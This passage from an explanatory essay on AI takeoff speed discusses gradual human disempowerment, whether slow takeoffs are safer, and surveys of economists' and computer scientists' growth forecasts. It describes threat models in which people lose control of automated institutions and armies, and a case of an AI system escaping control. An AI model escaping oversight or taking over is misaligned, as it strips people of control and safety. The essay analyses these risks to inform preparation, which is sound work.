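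Human control could end without violence. Christiano also imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nothing happens. A commenter on the essay argues that by then every effective army would consist of robots. Losing control of automated institutions would therefore also mean losing control of military force.

A slow decline can also end in collapse without any AI that seeks power. Jedlička describes a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption slowly wear society down until a crisis destroys it.

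A fast takeoff can also end in gradual disempowerment. Suppose an intelligence explosion lasts six months, the resulting AI obeys its operators, and nobody uses it to seize power. Companies would then have hundreds of millions of digital workers. 80,000 Hours expects these workers to spread much faster than earlier technologies, because they could drop into existing jobs. People would still spend years deciding what to hand over to AI, under the same competitive pressure as in a slow takeoff. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* treats gradual disempowerment as a major danger for worlds that survive the faster threats.

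Speed still affects which danger is more likely. Christiano acknowledges that if a takeoff is fast enough, AI may become uncontrollable before most of the world depends on it. The same basic problems would then arise inside an AI laboratory. Wide dependence is therefore more typical of a slow takeoff, though it can also follow a fast one that people survive. Slow takeoffs can also concentrate power, because the weaker version of gradual disempowerment does so without an intelligence explosion or a coup.

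### Is a slow takeoff safer?

Christiano thinks fast progress makes both of the problems he describes worse, but he is worried even if people have several years. Extra time lets researchers study failures in weaker systems and lawmakers respond to what happens. But he cautions that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one as a warning before the failure they can't recover from.

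A slow takeoff could also remove the protection people have while AI still needs them for physical work. If an AI system escaped after 15 years of robots building robots, the economy might already run without people. Governments would also have had years to build automated armies. If relations between them had worsened by then, as 80,000 Hours fears, there would be more conflicts that could set off Christiano's chain of failures.

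A slow takeoff would also expose people to danger for longer. If a one-year takeoff carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, a 15-year takeoff with a 1% risk each year would be worse, at 14% in total. The yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.7% for the slow takeoff to be safer. However, this comparison leaves out the 14 years after the fast takeoff, when people would be living with superhuman AI. If each of those years carried a 0.5% risk, the fast takeoff's total would rise to 16%, above the slow takeoff's 14%.

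These percentages are only illustrative, but they show that a slow takeoff is safer only if people use the time to lower the yearly risk. They can probably lower the risk of sudden loss of control, since they would have many more chances to test each generation of AI before building the next. The extra time helps less with gradual disempowerment, because people would become more dependent on AI while they were learning to manage it. They could limit that dependence by keeping enough trained staff and manual equipment to run essential services, though Christiano warns that doing this on a large scale might be very expensive.

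## Who expects which takeoff: training, methods and surveys

The risks governments prepare for depend partly on whose forecasts they trust. In a table in his 80,000 Hours article, Todd lists mathematics, philosophy, physics and computer science as the typical backgrounds of people who expect a fast takeoff, and economics as the typical background of people who expect a slow one. He is describing those who have thought most about the question, and he gives no data for this pattern.

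The claim covers only people who already expect a takeoff, so it is easy to misread. Suppose that of 1,000 economists, 40 expect a slow takeoff and 10 a fast one, while of 1,000 computer scientists, 20 expect a slow takeoff and 60 a fast one. Economists would then make up two-thirds of the slow camp, even though 95% of them would belong to neither camp. The backgrounds of leading authors are evidence about who is in each camp, but we would need a survey to learn what most economists or computer scientists expect.

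### The people in each camp

| Person | Training | View of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Mathematics | An intelligence explosion would follow from the first ultraintelligent machine |
| Yudkowsky | Self-taught, no degree | One system could quickly outrun the rest of the world |
| Kokotajlo | Philosophy | Superintelligence about a year after AI automates coding |
| Davidson | Physics and philosophy | Software progress could speed up severalfold |
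| Aschenbrenner | Economics, mathematics and statistics | Automated AI research leads to an intelligence explosion |
| Hanson | Physics, then social science | Output could double within months, across a whole economy |
| Christiano | Mathematics and computer science | Output doubles over four years before it doubles in one |
| Jones | Economics | Weak links could hold growth back for decades |
| Korinek | Economics | An intelligence explosion is possible, and governments should prepare |

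Todd's description fits Good, Kokotajlo, Davidson and Jones, but not Leopold Aschenbrenner, who studied economics as well as mathematics and then wrote *Situational Awareness*, which Todd lists with *AI 2027* as an example of the fast scenario. Yudkowsky has no formal training in any of the fields Todd names. Hanson is a professor of economics, but he trained in physics and worked as an AI researcher before his doctorate, and his view doesn't fit the slow column either.

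Christiano is the best-known computer scientist to argue for a slow takeoff. His slow takeoff might last only a few years, so he is less of an exception among computer scientists than the word "slow" suggests.

Much of the slow camp's case rests on work that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu did at Epoch AI, which 80,000 Hours calls one of the leading research groups at the intersection of AI and economics. They use standard growth models, but their conclusions are unusual among economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) places their work at the most optimistic end of economic research on AI.

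Chan and colleagues' warning about an intelligence explosion has 22 authors, including Korinek, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The paper argues that an explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for, so signing it doesn't commit Korinek to expecting one. He is affiliated with Anthropic as well as the University of Virginia, so we can't separate the effect of his training on his views from that of an employer.

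The economists who wrote with Cunningham are a clearer exception. Seven of the paper's nine authors list a university affiliation, and the other two work at METR. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, a standard tool of economics, yet they can't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. One of them, Basil Halperin, also worked with Davidson on the model in which growth explodes once AI takes over 13% of tasks in every sector.

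These people are on the list because they are well known, so we can't infer from them how common any view is in their fields. But at least some people trained in economics take a fast takeoff seriously.

### What most economists expect

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because most of the tasks it affects are low in value, hard to automate reliably, or both. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Korinek has modelled an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Much of the gap arises because Acemoglu and Korinek assume very different kinds of AI.

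To avoid this problem, Karger and colleagues described the AI before asking about its effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. About half of the AI experts worked in industry and the rest in policy. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly in a geopolitical forecasting tournament.

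The respondents forecast US economic growth for three levels of AI progress by 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Automated researchers compress years of work into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

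AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how quickly the economy would adopt it.

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress 47%. Their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. If progress was rapid, they expected 3.3% and then 3.5%. Both rates are below the average of about 4.1% between 1951 and 1973. Rapid progress would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, whereas under GATE's default settings world output becomes 30 times as large in 15 years.

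The typical economist in this survey therefore expects no takeoff. Even with rapid AI progress, the median economist saw only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s. Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth to average about 19% a year over four years.

However, the possibility now appears in mainstream economics. 80,000 Hours reproduces a chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that plots ordinary growth next to two singularity scenarios, one benign and one ending in human extinction.

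AI experts expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s if progress was rapid, compared with 4.0% for superforecasters and 4.5% for the public. The difference is clearer among the most optimistic respondents, with a quarter of the AI experts forecasting at least 10%, while the corresponding figure for economists was 4.5%. No group's median was close to the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive.

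### Economists and computer scientists on the same questions

The "AI experts" in that survey included policy researchers, so it isn't a direct test of what computer scientists think. A better comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a three-year survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the first study. In February 2026 it asked a separate sample about the same scenarios and counted computer scientists as a group of their own. Karger and colleagues report these medians:

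| Group | Chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 | US growth in 2045–2049, overall forecast | US growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Middle half of forecasts if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (54) | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.1–5.6% |
| Computer scientists (51) | 15% | 3.0% | 5.5% | 3.8–10.0% |
| AI experts (126) | 23% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.7–11.1% |
| Superforecasters (55) | 15% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 2.5–5.1% |
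| General public (706) | 20% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.5–7.8% |

Computer scientists were no more likely than economists to expect rapid AI progress, and the two groups had the same overall growth forecast. They differed only on the consequences of rapid progress. In that case, computer scientists expected growth of 5.5% a year, which doubles an economy in about 13 years, while economists expected 4.0%, which takes about 18. The gap was larger for 2025–2029, when computer scientists expected 5.0% and economists 3.0%.

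This supports a weak version of Todd's generalisation. Given the same AI, computer scientists expect faster growth than economists, though with about 50 people in each group, chance could explain part of the gap. Neither group's median forecast is close to a takeoff. A quarter of the computer scientists forecast growth of 10% or more, which would double the economy about every seven years. But 10% is only half of the upper mark in Davidson's measure of impact.

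Respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would later choose as closest to reality, so the percentages for rapid progress, such as 20%, are not quite their own estimates of the chance that AI will have all the abilities described. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising that report after an error involving a question framed this way.

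Growth forecasts are also an indirect measure of takeoff speed, because capabilities can take off well before output does. An AI Impacts survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), addresses the question more directly. The median estimate among its 2,778 respondents, all AI researchers, was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047.

According to 80,000 Hours, these researchers gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 40–60% chance of being broadly correct. But they gave only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly more capable than people within two years of AGI, a figure Todd considers too low. The longest explosion in his fast column takes one year, so the typical AI researcher did not expect a fast takeoff either. The survey was done before AI wrote most of the code at leading companies, and it can't be used to compare professions because it included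 only AI researchers.

In 2025, the Clark Center, which regularly polls leading US economists, asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth over the next decade. Karger and colleagues report that most agreed AI would increase productivity but were unsure by how much. The economists were asked whether they agreed, not for a growth figure, so the poll can't distinguish those who expect 3% growth from any who expect 30%.

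### Whether they disagree about AI or about economics

Todd thinks most arguments against explosive growth amount to arguments that sufficiently autonomous robots won't be possible. Cunningham similarly claimed in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about its economic effects.

Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16% came from disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. They conclude that economists disagree mainly about AI's economic effects.

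That conclusion depends partly on how small the economists expect those effects to be. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 7% to 20% raises the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If it added 30 points, the same change would raise the forecast by about 4 points. Disagreement about AI progress matters little among people who all think even rapid progress would barely affect growth, but it could matter a great deal between them and someone like Kokotajlo.

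The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of those is more likely counts as disagreement about economics. Respondents may have interpreted "rapid" differently. Those who departed from the description most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Even so, the survey is evidence against Todd's explanation, because many economists accepted highly capable robots for the sake of argument and still forecast modest growth.

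### How training could shape the forecasts

Economists learn to ask what becomes scarce when something else becomes cheap. In their written explanations, the economists surveyed most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary for general readers, also reports that some cited the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Others doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

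Physicists and computer scientists may be more used to asking what is possible in principle. The human brain shows that a system can learn with far less computation than today's AI models need, and the fruit fly shows that a complex machine can copy itself in about a week. These examples are good evidence that there is room for improvement, but they don't show how long it would take people or AI to achieve it. Historical growth rates do provide some evidence about pace, but only under past conditions.

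What history suggests about future growth depends on the period examined. Growth in rich countries has been steady for about a century, which makes an acceleration look unlikely. But over several thousand years, growth rose from almost nothing to perhaps 0.1% a year after agriculture began and to more than 1% during the industrial revolution. Ord describes one of the best-known studies of this acceleration, in which the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population size over the past million years.

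Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model mainly on data from before modern AI, but Coey argues that the last three to five years have brought important new information, and that AI may change quantities the model treats as fixed. For example, AI could help scientists find and combine earlier results, which would slow the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. It could also direct research towards more promising experiments.

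Todd's own explanation is that most economists implicitly treat AI as a tool that complements workers, whereas explosive growth follows almost automatically if machines replace them. Some survey answers fit this explanation. Economists worried that rapid AI progress would reduce output by causing many people to leave the workforce, which makes sense if production still needs those people, but much less if machines have taken over their work. The rapid scenario leaves both possibilities open, because in it AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, and the remaining tasks could be weak links that limit output.

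The Forecasting Research Institute found that the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh an ageing population, political conflict and other obstacles. Some of them doubted that US output would still be a meaningful measure, for instance if much of the growth took place in space.

The two groups' methods overlap more than these contrasts suggest. Most recent models of a software explosion build on an equation from Jones, although he is also a leading proponent of the weak-links argument. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones derived some of the first formal conditions under which AI could make growth explode.

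Ord notes that two computer scientists, Solomonoff and Moravec, had reached similar ideas earlier. In their equations, AI supplies the research labour, and growth can follow a wider range of patterns than in Jones's equation. Ord, a philosopher, shows that a singularity is harder to achieve than the economists' equation implies, though economists are usually more sceptical than philosophers.

### Who studies the question and who employs them

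Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is absurd is unlikely to spend a year modelling one. Davidson works at Forethought, an institute founded to study the impact of AI. Its staff may hold their views because of their training, or they may have joined because they already held them. The group expecting a fast takeoff could include many philosophers even if most philosophers have never considered the subject.

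Selection affects the surveys too. Of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, which took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. All but two of these economists came from groups chosen for their work on AI or on growth and technology. Their overall forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029 was higher than eight of nine forecasts from government agencies, banks and other organisations, so they may expect more from AI than most economists do.

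Where people work could affect their expectations as much as their training does. Staff at AI companies have better information because they see systems before the public does, but they may also own shares that rise in value when people expect rapid progress. Chan and colleagues include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, though most of the group works elsewhere.

The LEAP results suggest that where forecasters work isn't the whole explanation. For 2025–2029, computer scientists expected 5.0% growth under rapid progress, while the AI experts, a group that includes company staff, expected 4.0%. The superforecasters, whom the researchers chose for accuracy rather than profession, usually gave forecasts closer to the economists' than to the AI experts'. Part of the economists' caution may therefore come from a habit of starting from past rates, which people can acquire without studying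 economics.

The survey may have encouraged that habit by displaying historical data prominently next to the questions. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could have anchored respondents' forecasts to the past.

### Why background is weak evidence about who is right

A takeoff forecast draws on at least two subjects, AI and economics. It depends on how much algorithms improve when more researchers work on them, and on how much improvements in AI raise economic output. Computer scientists have more direct experience of the first and economists of the second. Neither profession has observed machines replacing most human labour, so both have to extrapolate to conditions in which nobody has tested their expertise. Superforecasters also have to extrapolate, because their record comes largely from geopolitical questions that resolved within a few years, and growth in the late 2040s is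 a very different thing to forecast.

Professional background doesn't predict people's forecasts very well. In the LEAP survey, the middle half of economists expected growth of 3.1% to 5.6% under rapid progress, and the middle half of computer scientists expected 3.8% to 10.0%, so a forecast of 5% could easily come from either group. Karger and colleagues also find that forecasts differ much less between groups than within them.

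Someone's training can help explain why they overlook an argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. If a robot factory can't run without human electricians, that limits its growth whether an economist or a physicist points it out. Likewise, the accuracy of an estimate that doubling research effort more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms doesn't depend on the training of the person who cites it.

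The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out over time which group forecasts best. The results for 2030 may not help much, because economists, AI experts and superforecasters all have a median forecast of 2.5% growth. They disagree mainly about growth under rapid AI progress, and those forecasts can be scored only if rapid progress happens.
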